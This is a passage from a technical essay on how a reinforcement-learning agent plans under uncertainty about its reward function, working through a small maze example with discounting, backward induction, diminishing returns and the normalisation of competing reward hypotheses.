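They also prove that crossing out hypotheses is guaranteed to work only if each hypothesis is compatible with just one of the possible messages. An agent that asks its designers "Is the goal a door of any colour?" and gets a truthful yes or no can safely cross out the hypotheses that the answer rules out. If it asks them to name one wrong hypothesis, it also needs to consider how they choose which one to name.

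### What changes as time passes

The agent's expected remaining return depends on its credences and on the returns still available under each hypothesis. New evidence changes the credences. The available returns can change even if the agent learns nothing about the reward, because it may collect rewards or lose access to them. For example, its first visit to the blue door collects all the reward available under "any door, once". If a gate locked behind the agent on its way to the window, it would be unable to collect any more reward under either door hypothesis.

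A hypothesis can also stop mattering because too little time is left. If an episode has a fixed last turn and the agent is at the window with one turn to go, it can't reach the door two steps away. The hypothesis "Any door, each turn" then has a remaining return of 0 under every policy, so it no longer affects which policy is best. With ten turns left, it could still have changed what the agent should do.

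In an episode with no fixed end and a constant discount factor, the horizon doesn't get closer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that a constant risk of death can justify this kind of discounting. A discount factor of 0.9 then corresponds to a one-in-ten chance each turn that the episode will end. Surviving a hundred turns doesn't make the end more likely on the next turn, so an agent that chose to stay at the window faces the same choice every turn and should stay there until it receives new evidence.

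Training episodes always ended at the red door, so the continuation of an episode may itself be evidence. Armstrong treats it only as a condition for having further choices to make. But if the designers would probably have ended the episode at the real goal, its continuation after the agent visits the blue door counts against both door hypotheses. Suppose they would have been equally likely to end it at the window if a red-object hypothesis were true. Then, if the episode continues after both visits, the door and red-object credences fall by the same factor, and their ratio is unchanged. If episodes can stop automatically only at doors, the continuation counts against the door hypotheses alone and gives the agent more reason to stay at the window.

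### A changed action and a changed plan

An agent changes its plan when it reaches some history and prefers a different action from the one its original policy specified. A change of direction can be part of the original plan. For example, an agent that goes to the door, then walks to the window and stays there may be following a single policy that it chose before its first step.

An agent that maximises the probability-weighted sum and updates by Bayes' rule has no reason to change its plan. Suppose h is a history that the agent might reach after t turns. Let Pᵢ(h | π) be the probability of reaching it under hypothesis Rᵢ, and P(h | π) the probability averaged over all the hypotheses. As seen from the start, the rewards that come after h contribute

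Σᵢ pᵢ Pᵢ(h | π) γᵗ Vᵢ(π | h) = P(h | π) γᵗ Σᵢ pᵢ(h) Vᵢ(π | h)

The two sides are equal because pᵢ Pᵢ(h | π) = P(h | π) pᵢ(h) by Bayes' rule. The sum on the right is what the agent will maximise if it reaches h, and the terms in front of that sum don't depend on what the agent does after h. The same continuation is therefore best whether the agent evaluates it at the start or at h, so an agent that plans properly at the start has already chosen it.

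A policy includes the agent's reactions to evidence. If an agent plans to read a note and then go to whichever side it names, the agent is still following its plan when the note names the left side and it turns left. An agent that plans for its current mean reward function as if its credences were final may have to change its plan when evidence arrives, because the plan didn't provide for it. If the agent sees a red door that it had thought impossible, P(h | π) is zero, so the original calculation gives no reason to prefer one response over another.

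The proof also depends on the form of the discount. After t turns, a constant discount factor multiplies all later rewards by the same factor, γᵗ, so the order of the policies doesn't change. Lattimore and Hutter prove that plans stay the same in every environment only if the weights an agent puts on future turns keep the same proportions over time. A fixed last turn also meets this condition, but a horizon that always lies the same number of turns ahead does not.

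Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent cares only about the current turn and the next one. Each turn, it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward rises slightly over time, from 2/3 on the second turn to 3/4 on the third and so on. The agent always plans to collect on the next turn, but when that turn comes it puts it off again, so it never receives anything. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, it would have stuck to its plan and collected on the third turn.

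Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to model people, can have a similar effect. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of an agent that buys a gym membership and then prefers to go home. It isn't clear which policy is best for such an agent, because the answer depends on when one asks.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its later actions. The agent in the maze avoids this mistake if it knows from the start that it will gain nothing more from the one-off rewards after collecting them.

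### What the state has to record

To follow a plan with a switch in it, the agent needs to know which part of the plan it has reached, not just its position. If its rule depends only on position, it will go in the same direction every time it returns to the start, so it can visit the door or the window but never both.

Rewards that aren't one-off can also depend on earlier events. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of rewarding a robot for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. An agent that doesn't take such events into account will perform worse than it could.

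The usual remedy is to add the missing information to the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) explains that when the agent is rewarded only the first time it achieves a goal, one extra bit is enough to record whether it has done so yet. The paper's smallest example has two states, one where the goal is true and one where it is false. Adding the bit turns these into four states, only one of which carries a reward. The agent can then use ordinary planning methods, and the resulting policy has the same value in the original problem.

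In the maze, the state needs one bit to record whether the agent has visited the door and another for the window. There are three positions and four combinations of bits, but being at the door or the window sets the bit for that place. This leaves eight states, with four at the starting position, two at the door and two at the window. If evidence about the reward can still arrive, the state must also include the agent's credences or enough of the history to calculate them.

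Each additional one-off reward can double the number of states, and Thiébaux and colleagues point out that many planning methods slow down as that number grows. The irrelevance criterion helps keep that number small. If evidence refutes "any door, once" before the agent visits the door, the agent no longer needs to record whether it has been there. Once it has visited both objects, neither bit can change, so if no more evidence is coming, it can plan its remaining turns from its position alone.

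## The maze worked through with numbers

With only eight states, the maze is small enough to solve by hand. The blue door is one step to the left of the start and the red window is one step to the right, so the agent can reach either on turn 1 and needs two turns to walk from one to the other. A reward on turn t counts 0.9 to the power t. (Earlier examples counted the first reward in full. The difference multiplies every total by 0.9 and doesn't change which plan is best.)

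Four of the credences in the previous section affect the choice: 0.30 for any door once, 0.20 for any red object once, 0.04 for any door each turn and 0.06 for any red object each turn. The two red-door hypotheses share the other 0.40. In this example, every reward is 1, the episode never ends and no more evidence about the reward will arrive. The agent can therefore plan with the mean reward function, which gives 0.34 for its first turn at the door and 0.04 for each later turn there, and 0.26 for its first turn at the window and 0.06 for each later turn there. Armstrong gives no credences, distances or discount factor, so all these numbers are invented.

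### Six plans compared

Suppose the agent reaches the door on turn 1, then walks to the window, arrives on turn 3 and stays there forever. Its return is 0.9 under "any door, once" and 0.729 under "any red object, once". Under "any door, each turn" it earns 0.9 for its single turn at the door. Under "any red object, each turn" it earns 0.729 on turn 3, 0.656 on turn 4 and so on, which adds up to 7.29. Multiplying each return by the credence in that hypothesis gives the first row of the table.

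| Plan | Any door, once | Any red object, once | Any door, each turn | Any red object, each turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, then window for good | 0.270 | 0.146 | 0.036 | 0.437 | 0.889 |
| Window, door, then window for good | 0.219 | 0.180 | 0.029 | 0.408 | 0.836 |
| Window, then door for good | 0.219 | 0.180 | 0.292 | 0.054 | 0.744 |
| Door, window, then door for good | 0.270 | 0.146 | 0.272 | 0.044 | 0.732 |
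| Window only | 0 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.720 |
| Door only | 0.270 | 0 | 0.360 | 0 | 0.630 |

The best plan is to go to the door and then stay at the window. Nearly half of its expected return of 0.889 comes from "any red object, each turn", which has a credence of only 0.06 but gives a reward every turn. The actual return may be far from 0.889, with a 40% chance of nothing, a 54% chance of 0.9 or 0.729, and a 6% chance of 7.29.

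The most probable hypothesis, "red door, once" (0.32), has no column because it adds nothing to any plan. An agent that followed only that hypothesis would have no reason to choose one of these plans over another.

The agent ends at the window because the each-turn reward is more likely there than at the door. It goes to the door first for two reasons. The best plan is worth 0.053 more than the runner-up, in which the agent starts at the window, visits the door and comes back. Of this, 0.017 comes from the one-off rewards, because starting at the door brings forward a reward with credence 0.30 by two turns and delays one with credence 0.20 by the same amount, a gain of 0.10 × (0.9 − 0.729). The other 0.036 comes from the each-turn rewards, mainly because the agent can settle at the window on turn 3 if it starts at the door, but not until turn 5 if it starts at the window. The door would therefore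 still come first if the two one-off rewards were equally likely.

### Swapping two credences, then lowering the discount factor

If we swap the credences of the two each-turn hypotheses, "any door, each turn" has 0.06 and "any red object, each turn" has 0.04. Everything else stays the same. The middle column below gives the totals after the swap, and the last column gives them with a discount factor of 0.5 as well.

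| Plan | Original credences, discount 0.9 | Swapped credences, discount 0.9 | Swapped credences, discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, then window for good | **0.889** | 0.761 | **0.215** |
| Window, door, then window for good | 0.836 | 0.715 | 0.168 |
| Window, then door for good | 0.744 | **0.872** | 0.173 |
| Door, window, then door for good | 0.732 | 0.853 | 0.214 |
| Window only | 0.720 | 0.540 | 0.140 |
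| Door only | 0.630 | 0.810 | 0.210 |

After the swap, the agent should go to the window first and then stay at the door. It visits the less likely one-off target first, even though the one-off rewards haven't changed, because it now does better by finishing at the door. Going to the door first would still gain 0.017 on the one-off rewards, but it would lose 0.036 on the each-turn rewards, because the agent would have to walk to the window and back before settling. With the one-off credences still adding up to 0.50, going to the door first would be better only if the credence in the one-off door reward exceeded that in the one-off window reward by more than about 0.21, instead of the current 0.10.

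With a discount factor of 0.5, rewards lose half their value every turn, and the agent again goes to the door first. It then walks to the window and stays there, even though the reward given every turn is more likely to be at the door. When it arrives on turn 3, staying at the window adds another 0.00500 to its total, while walking back to the door would add only 0.00375. Walking back would mean missing a turn of reward, and at this discount that loss outweighs the door's higher probability.

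### Working backwards from the last decision

When we compare a list of plans, the list may omit the best one. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, describes the classical approach as computing the return of every feasible policy and choosing the policy with the highest, and points out that this is often impractical. If the agent can step or stand still each turn, our small maze has 8,119 possible routes over ten turns and more than 54 million over twenty.

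Bellman proposed working out what to do in each state instead. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. The agent can therefore solve the later decisions before the earlier ones, which is called backward induction. An endless episode has no last turn to start from, so the agent starts from the last stage of the maze, when it has visited both objects. By then it has collected every one-off reward and only has to decide where to spend the rest of its time.

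This calculation uses the original credences and the discount factor of 0.9. An option's value is its expected return from the next turn onwards, with a reward on the next turn multiplied by 0.9, one on the turn after that by 0.81, and so on. A reward of 1 on every future turn is then worth 9, or 8.1 if the agent has to spend a turn walking before the rewards start.

Once the agent has visited both objects, it should end at the window. If it is already there, staying is worth 0.06 × 9 = 0.540 and returning to the door is worth 0.04 × 8.1 = 0.324, so it should stay. If it is at the door, staying is worth 0.04 × 9 = 0.360 and going to the window is worth 0.06 × 8.1 = 0.486, so it should go.

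At the earlier stage, when the agent has visited only one object, it should visit the other. If it is at the door, it can walk to the window, collect 0.26 on arrival two turns later and then stay for a further 0.540. This is worth 0.81 × (0.26 + 0.540) = 0.648, compared with 0.360 for staying at the door. If it is at the window, it can walk to the door, collect 0.34 and then return to the window, which we just found to be worth 0.486. This is worth 0.81 × (0.34 + 0.486) = 0.669, compared with 0.540 for staying at the window.

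At the start, going to the door is worth 0.9 × (0.34 + 0.648) = 0.889, and going to the window is worth 0.9 × (0.26 + 0.669) = 0.836. These are the totals of the two best plans in the first table. The same calculation gives the following best moves for the three versions of the maze, with the value of the alternative in brackets.

| Situation | Original credences, discount 0.9 | Swapped credences, discount 0.9 | Swapped credences, discount 0.5 |
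|---|---|---|---|
| At the window, both visited | Stay, 0.540 (go 0.324) | Go to door, 0.486 (stay 0.360) | Stay, 0.040 (go 0.030) |
| At the door, both visited | Go to window, 0.486 (stay 0.360) | Stay, 0.540 (go 0.324) | Stay, 0.060 (go 0.020) |
| At the door, window not visited | Go to window, 0.648 (stay 0.360) | Go to window, 0.588 (stay 0.540) | Go to window, 0.070 (stay 0.060) |
| At the window, door not visited | Go to door, 0.669 (stay 0.540) | Go to door, 0.729 (stay 0.360) | Go to door, 0.105 (stay 0.040) |
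| At the start | Door, 0.889 (window 0.836) | Window, 0.872 (door 0.853) | Door, 0.215 (window 0.173) |

The agent never gains by waiting a few turns before moving on. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying one more turn and then leaving is worth one tenth of the value of staying forever plus nine tenths of the value of leaving now. This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two values.

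The agent also gains nothing by turning round halfway, because any reason to change course would already have applied before it set out. *Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zahavy, Hasidim and colleagues, 2019) shows that in mazes with several one-off rewards and no randomness, the best policy always takes the shortest path to some reward and makes decisions only at reward locations.

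In the middle column, the agent's last decision determines its first. It starts at the window, although its first turn there is worth only 0.24, against 0.36 at the door. Its prospects after the window are worth 0.729, against 0.588 after the door, because from the window it can walk to the door and remain there. This difference of 0.141 outweighs the 0.12 it gives up on the first turn. With the discount factor at 0.5, the agent stays at whichever object it visits last, so starting at the door doesn't commit it to a second walk. Its prospects after the door are then only 0.035 worse than after the window, which is too little to outweigh the 0.12.

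An agent that took the more valuable first visit would lose only 0.019 in the swapped maze, but the loss can be much larger with more rewards. Zahavy and colleagues give an example with a single reward on one side of the agent and a cluster of n − 1 rewards slightly further away on the other. An agent that always goes to the nearest reward collects the single one first. By the time it reaches the cluster, discounting has made those rewards almost worthless, so it gets only about 1/n of the best possible return.

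Finding the best order also becomes harder as the number of rewards grows. In general, the problem is a discounted version of the travelling salesman problem and is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. It is much easier when the rewards lie on a line. Zahavy and colleagues explain that the agent's next target is then always the nearest uncollected reward on its left or right, so the collected rewards form one unbroken stretch. A calculation from the last reward back to the first therefore needs a number of states that grows only with the square of the number of rewards. Their rewards are all one-off, so the agent has nothing left to decide after collecting them. Armstrong's each-turn hypotheses add a final choice of where to stay, and in the swapped maze this choice reverses the order of the visits.

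### Where the discount factor changes the plan

Once the agent has visited both objects, it should leave one for the other only if

γ × (each-turn credence at the other object) > (each-turn credence here)

because walking two steps means missing one turn of reward. If the objects were d steps apart, the agent would miss d − 1 turns, and γ would be raised to the power d − 1. In the swapped maze, an agent at the window should return to the door if 0.06γ is more than 0.04, which requires a discount factor above two thirds. This condition holds at 0.9 but not at 0.5.

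Repeating the backward calculation for other discount factors, with the swapped credences, gives four different best plans.

| Discount factor | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.36 | Door only |
| About 0.36 to 0.67 | Door, then window for good |
| About 0.67 to 0.84 | Door, window, then door for good |
| Above about 0.84 | Window, then door for good |

An agent with a very low discount factor cares almost entirely about its first reward, so it goes to the door, where the first visit is worth more, and never walks on to the window. As the discount factor rises, the agent becomes willing to visit the window after the door, and at higher values to walk back to the door as well. Above about 0.84, it goes to the window first, even though that first visit is worth less, so that it can settle at the door sooner.

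*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, in an environment without randomness, the best policy changes with the discount factor for some reward function if and only if the agent can face a choice between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one. The start of the swapped maze offers this choice, since the window gives less on turn 1 but leads to a better position later.

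In a small example from *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the preferred route changes at a discount factor of exactly one third. Above that value, the agent takes the route with the larger total reward, and below it, the route that gives reward sooner. The paper cites Blackwell's result that, in episodes of limited length, there is a discount factor above which the best discounted policies also maximise the undiscounted total. In the swapped maze, raising the discount factor beyond about 0.84 no longer changes the agent's plan.

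*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a similar change in an experiment with a planning agent that knew its environment. The agent could take a reward of 4 every turn or follow a plan that gave a larger reward later. With a discount factor of 0.4 or less, it always took the immediate reward and earned 792 in total, while at 0.6 or more it followed the longer plan and earned 33,000. It kept to its earlier plan at every discount factor tested, which fits the earlier result that a constant discount factor doesn't cause changes of plan.

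At 0.5, however, the agent sometimes switched between the two kinds of behaviour. The two options were then close in value, and the planner looked only ten turns ahead, which at some points left out too much of the longer plan's reward. A similar error can occur in the numbered maze. With the swapped credences and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has visited both objects and is at the window should return to the door. If it looks only three turns ahead, staying appears to be worth 0.098 and returning 0.092, so it stays. If it looks four turns ahead, returning is worth 0.132 and staying 0.124.

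### Armstrong's conclusions and the invented numbers

Armstrong concludes that the red-door hypotheses are irrelevant in the new maze and that the one-off hypotheses become irrelevant after the agent has visited both objects. Both conclusions hold for any credences, distances and discount factor, as long as no red door can appear and the agent can't earn the one-off rewards again.

His advice to visit both objects does depend on them. Suppose we keep the original credences and a discount factor of 0.9 but move the door further to the left. If the door is two steps from the start, going to the door first and then staying at the window is still best, by 0.748 to 0.744. If it is three steps away, the best plan is to go straight to the window and never leave, which gives 0.720, compared with 0.630 for going to the door first. The agent never visits the door, even though "any door, once" is more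 probable than any other hypothesis under which it could earn a reward.

Which object the agent should visit first depends on its credences in the each-turn hypotheses, as well as on the two factors Armstrong names, the layout and the relative probabilities of the two one-off rewards. The swapped maze has the same layout and one-off credences as before, but the order changes, so the agent has to take the each-turn credences into account from the start.

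He also advises standing forever beside the object that is more likely to give a reward each turn. This is right if the agent loses little reward by walking there compared with what it gains by staying, for example when the discount factor is close to 1 and the episode will last indefinitely. The advice fails in the swapped maze at a discount factor of 0.5. Even at 0.9, the agent should cross to the other object only if that object's each-turn reward is more than about 11% likelier than that of the object it is standing beside. These comparisons also assume that each turn beside an object gives as much reward as a one-off visit, and a different scale could change the order.

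Armstrong makes the later choices conditional on the episode not having ended. In the numbered maze, the episode never ends, which is a generous assumption for an agent whose training episodes always stopped at the door. If reaching the door might end the episode, the agent risks losing everything it could have earned at the window. Bellman gives an example with a similar risk, in which a machine can mine gold in either of two places, but each use may break it permanently. The best policy is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss, but he cites a counterexample showing that this rule fails in more complicated problems.

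Backward induction still works in the maze. With the original credences and distances, suppose that when the agent first reaches the door, it collects the door's reward and the episode then ends with probability q, whichever hypothesis is true. If q is below about 0.23, the agent should still go to the door first. Between about 0.23 and 0.33, it should go to the window, then to the door, and back to the window if the episode continues. Above about 0.33, it should go to the window and stay there, because visiting the door would put too much of its future reward at risk.

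## Pursuing one hypothesis or several

In the numbered maze, the agent visits both objects to collect the one-off rewards, then spends the rest of the episode beside one of them to collect an each-turn reward. Both choices maximise the same weighted sum, and they differ because only the one-off rewards run out.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose the agent has 100 turns to divide between the blue door and the red window. The two objects are side by side, so it loses no time moving between them, and there is no discounting. It gives credence 0.6 to a hypothesis that rewards turns at the door and 0.4 to one that rewards turns at the window. If it spends n turns at the door, its expected return is

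0.6 f(n) + 0.4 f(100 − n)

where f(n) is the return from n turns at the right object.

If every turn is worth 1, then f(n) = n. Moving a turn from the window to the door gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, however many turns the agent has already moved, so it should spend all 100 at the door.

Now suppose that f(n) = √n. The first turn is still worth 1, but the hundredth adds only about 0.05. The agent should keep adding turns at the door until one more there would be worth no more than one more at the window. The slope of √n is 1/(2√n), so the two are equal when

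0.6/√n = 0.4/√(100 − n), which gives n/(100 − n) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25

The agent therefore spends about 69 turns at the door and 31 at the window. Its expected return is 7.21, compared with 6 if it spent all 100 turns at the door and 7.07 if it divided them equally. With logarithmic returns, the condition becomes 0.6/n = 0.4/(100 − n), so the agent divides its turns in proportion to its credences, 60 to 40.

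More generally, if f(n) = nᵃ with a between 0 and 1, the ratio of turns is the ratio of credences raised to the power 1/(1 − a). The table gives the best division, in whole turns, for three pairs of credences.

| Return from n turns | Credences 0.501 and 0.499 | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Credences 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| n to the power 0.9 | 51 and 49 | 98 and 2 | 100 and 0 |
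| √n | 50 and 50 | 69 and 31 | 99 and 1 |
| log n | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 | 90 and 10 |

The second row is almost linear, yet it turns a 100–0 division into 51–49 when the credences are nearly equal. An agent with linear returns commits itself on the slightest difference in credence, and even a small amount of curvature prevents this. When one hypothesis is much more probable, the agent still gives it nearly all the turns unless returns diminish quickly. (The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so log n would force the agent to spend a turn on any hypothesis with positive credence. Using log(1 + n) avoids this and moves at most one turn in the table.)

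A one-off reward is the extreme case. The first turn at an object is worth 1 and later turns there are worth nothing. The agent should therefore spend one turn at each object, whatever its credences, and it doesn't matter what it does with the other 98 turns. This is why the agent in the maze moves on after its first visit to the door.

Armstrong gives the left-or-right robot a much milder form of diminishing returns. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. He concludes that for any discount factor below 1, and any credences above zero, the robot should return to both squares infinitely often. The value of another turn on the same square slowly approaches zero, while a first turn on the other square keeps its value, so the robot eventually gains by crossing over.

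The robot may take a very long time to first visit the right square. With credences of 0.99 and 0.01, a turn on the right is worth at most 0.01, so the robot has no reason to leave the left square until a turn on the left is worth less than 0.01. This requires log n to exceed 98, which takes more than 10⁴² turns. A robot that visits the right square infinitely often can therefore still ignore the less likely hypothesis for any practical length of time.

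The discount factor also determines whether the agent keeps alternating. In the 100-turn example, the order of the turns makes no difference, so the agent could spend its 69 turns at the door and then cross over once. With discounting, it should take the most valuable turns early, which is a reason to go back and forth. Armstrong notes that if the episode never ends and there is no discounting, the robot has no best policy, because it would have to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right.

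He thinks most human preferences have diminishing returns. A little more friendship might make up for a little less fun, but a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both. If a reward function simply added up friendship and fun, an agent maximising it might give up one of them entirely.

### When evidence refutes a hypothesis

An agent that divides its effort among hypotheses and an agent that pursues only one respond differently to evidence. Suppose the agent in the 100-turn example has square-root returns and has spent 35 turns at the door and 15 at the window when it learns that the window hypothesis is false. It should spend the remaining 50 turns at the door. An agent with linear returns would have been at the door all along, so it would stay there. It would change course only if the evidence refuted the hypothesis it was pursuing.

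With three hypotheses, the agent also has to decide how to divide the turns it no longer needs for a hypothesis that has been ruled out. Suppose the credences are 0.5 for the door, 0.3 for the window and 0.2 for a lamp. If the agent learns before the first turn that the door hypothesis is false, its credences for the window and the lamp become 0.6 and 0.4.

| Return from n turns | Door, window and lamp before the evidence | Window and lamp afterwards |
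|---|---|---|
| n | 100, 0 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| √n | 66, 24 and 10 | 69 and 31 |
| log n | 50, 30 and 20 | 60 and 40 |

With linear returns, the agent switches from the door to the window and never visits the lamp. In the other two rows, it visited all three objects from the start. It now divides the door's turns between the window and the lamp in the same ratio as before, apart from rounding, because that ratio depends only on their relative credences, which the evidence doesn't change.

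Removing an irrelevant hypothesis never changes the best policy, but the door hypothesis was relevant because the agent was pursuing it with turns it could have used elsewhere. If an object gives its reward only once, the hypothesis becomes irrelevant after one visit. Under square-root or logarithmic returns, the hypothesis stays relevant as long as the agent can reach the object, although each further visit adds less reward.

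### The Pareto boundary

We can plot each policy as a point, with its return under the door hypothesis on the horizontal axis and its return under the window hypothesis on the vertical axis. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. The Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto boundary, the outer edge of what the agent can achieve. An agent that gives every hypothesis some credence and maximises the weighted sum always chooses a point on this boundary, because any policy that did better under one hypothesis and no worse under the others would have a higher sum.

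With linear returns, the boundary in the 100-turn example is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). With square-root returns, it is a quarter circle of radius 10, because the squares of the two returns are n and 100 − n, which add up to 100.

Policies with the same expected return lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the credences. To find the best policy, we move this line outwards until it only just touches the boundary. If the boundary is straight, the line touches it at one end, unless the two slopes are equal and every point on the boundary ties. As the credence in the door hypothesis falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the best policy jumps from one end to the other. On the quarter circle, the point of contact moves gradually, and the same change in credence makes the agent reallocate less than half a turn from the door to the window. Armstrong therefore expects small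 errors in the agent's credences to do little harm when the boundary is rounded, but they can send the agent to one extreme or the other when it is straight.

A boundary can also curve inwards if each turn earns more the longer the agent stays in one place. With f(n) = n²/100, spending all 100 turns at one object returns 100 if that object is the right one, but dividing them equally returns only 25 under each hypothesis. Tossing a coin and then committing to one object gives an expected return of 50 under each. Such random choices can reach any point on the straight line between the two ends, so the boundary of expected returns never needs to curve inwards. But the agent never has to randomise, because one of the ends is always at least as good as any random choice between them.

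In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, Diffractor explains that if an agent can randomise, any point on the boundary maximises some weighted sum, and that the proof lets us recover the weights. If an agent with square-root returns spends 80 turns at the door and 20 at the window, its weights must be two to one in favour of the door, because √(80/20) = 2. But the weights alone don't show whether the agent considers the door hypothesis more likely or its reward larger.

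### Rewards that help or hinder each other

The earlier robot with a compromise square is an example of what Armstrong calls gains from trade. His full version has a second compromise square, with the two rewards reversed. The boundary has a corner at each of the four squares, and the robot chooses the same square over a range of credences.

| Credence in U_L | Best square | Reward per turn under U_L | Reward per turn under U_R |
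|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.625 | Left | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | Compromise, better for U_L | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | Compromise, better for U_R | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Below 0.375 | Right | 0 | 1 |

If a credence fell from just above 0.5 to just below it, U_L would lose 0.2 units per turn with the compromise squares and 1 unit per turn without them. The robot goes to the end squares only when it is fairly confident, even though none of the rewards has diminishing returns.

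In the variant where one square gives 1.5 under U_L and −0.1 under U_R, and another does the opposite, the boundary is again a straight line, and the same small change in credence reduces the reward under U_L by 1.6 a turn. Armstrong at first attributed the difference between the two variants to whether the rewards were positive-sum or negative-sum, but corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that the harmful squares have the higher total, 1.4 compared with 1.2. The problem is that the robot can get the most reward under one hypothesis only by getting less under the other than if it had done nothing.

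He distinguishes this from ordinary competition for resources. If time spent at the door is only time lost at the window, diminishing returns give the agent a reason to divide its time between them. But diminishing returns can't solve the problem when progress under one hypothesis is a loss under another. His example pairs a reward for keeping people happy with negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters.

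### When one hypothesis has more to give

The best policy also depends on the size of the rewards, because rescaling one hypothesis's rewards stretches an axis of the graph and changes where the line touches the boundary. In the numbered maze with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that goes straight to an object and stays there earns 0.9 under a one-off reward and 9 under an each-turn reward. An each-turn hypothesis can contribute more than its one-off counterpart if its credence is more than a tenth of the counterpart's. In the swapped maze, for an agent that goes to the door and stays there, "any door, each turn" adds 0.54 to the expected return with a credence of 0.06, while "any door, once" adds only 0.27 with a credence of 0.30.

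Whether this is a mistake depends on what a reward of 1 means. All six hypotheses give 1 for reaching the red door in training. If the agent uses that event to set a common unit, more is at stake in a long episode under the each-turn hypotheses, and the agent is right to give them more weight. But the agent could instead assume that the whole task matters equally to its designers under every hypothesis. Then a single visit under a one-off reward should count as much as an entire episode under an each-turn reward. The training data are compatible with both assumptions.

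Armstrong explains in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* why preferences alone don't determine how large one utility function's numbers should be relative to another's. Doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give a similar example from ethics in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the average. If we assume that the two theories agree on how much is at stake in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will decide almost all questions about population size in a world of billions, even if we give it much less credence. If we assume instead that they agree about a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism will decide almost all of them.

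The problem gets worse with more hypotheses. Armstrong compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Some hypotheses in a large mixture will be easy to satisfy, and the agent will put its effort into those unless they are very improbable.

Uncertainty about diminishing returns can have the same effect. In the 100-turn example with square-root returns and credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent spends 69 turns at the door. If a quarter of the credence in the window hypothesis (0.1) goes to a version with linear returns at the window, the agent should spend only 7 turns at the door and 93 at the window, because 100 turns are worth 100 under the linear version and only 10 under the others. A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post raised this worry about slowly diminishing rewards, and Armstrong replied that the agent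 should rescale them. If the agent divides the rewards under each hypothesis by their maximum, which is 100 for the linear version and 10 for the others, it spends 68 turns at the door.

### Normalising by range and by variance

Normalisation means rescaling every hypothesis to a common standard before adding them up. Range normalisation divides each return by the gap between the best and worst returns that any available policy can achieve under that hypothesis:

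Vᵢ(π) ÷ (highest Vᵢ − lowest Vᵢ)

Variance normalisation divides each reward function by the standard deviation of its returns across policies, so that every hypothesis has a variance of 1. It requires a probability distribution over policies, because policies with unusual returns affect the variance more if they are likely.

Economists have long used the range method to compare people's preferences. *Fair Utilitarianism* traces it to Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan. Karni and Weymark use the name "relative utilitarianism" for the rule that scales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and maximises the sum across society.

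In the maze, the agent can always stand still and earn nothing, so the range under each hypothesis is the best return attainable under that hypothesis. The table compares the six plans for the swapped maze at a discount factor of 0.9, before and after dividing by that return.

| Plan | Original rewards | After range normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Window, then door for good | **0.872** | 0.496 |
| Door, window, then door for good | 0.853 | **0.511** |
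| Door only | 0.810 | 0.360 |
| Door, then window for good | 0.761 | 0.500 |
| Window, door, then window for good | 0.715 | 0.478 |
| Window only | 0.540 | 0.240 |

The divisor is 9 for the each-turn rewards and 0.9 for the one-off rewards, so normalisation has the same effect as cutting the each-turn credences from 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.006 and 0.004. The door is the likelier one-off target, and visiting it first is now worth more than settling there two turns sooner. The agent therefore begins at the door, and it still returns there after visiting the window.

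Variance normalisation gives the same plan if the agent treats these six plans as equally likely. The one-off rewards each have a standard deviation of about 0.32 and the each-turn rewards about 3.65, a ratio of about 11 instead of 10. Armstrong observes that all the usual methods agree when the utility functions are exactly symmetric. The door and the window are the same distance from the start, so neither method favours one over the other. The methods differ from the original scale only in how they weigh a single visit against a long stay.

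In less symmetric cases, normalising by range and by variance can give very different results. Suppose one hypothesis assigns a reward of 1 to five of ten options and 0 to the other five, while another assigns 1 to one option, 0 to another and 0.5 to the remaining eight. Both have a range of 1, so range normalisation leaves them unchanged. But their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.22, so variance normalisation more than doubles the second hypothesis's rewards relative to the first's.

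Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think range normalisation gives too much influence to hypotheses of the first kind. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with an upper limit of ten billion happy lives and a lower limit of ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes lying as wrong under the theory that forbids it as condemning ten billion people to agony is under utilitarianism. It therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the theory that forbids lying is 0.000001%.

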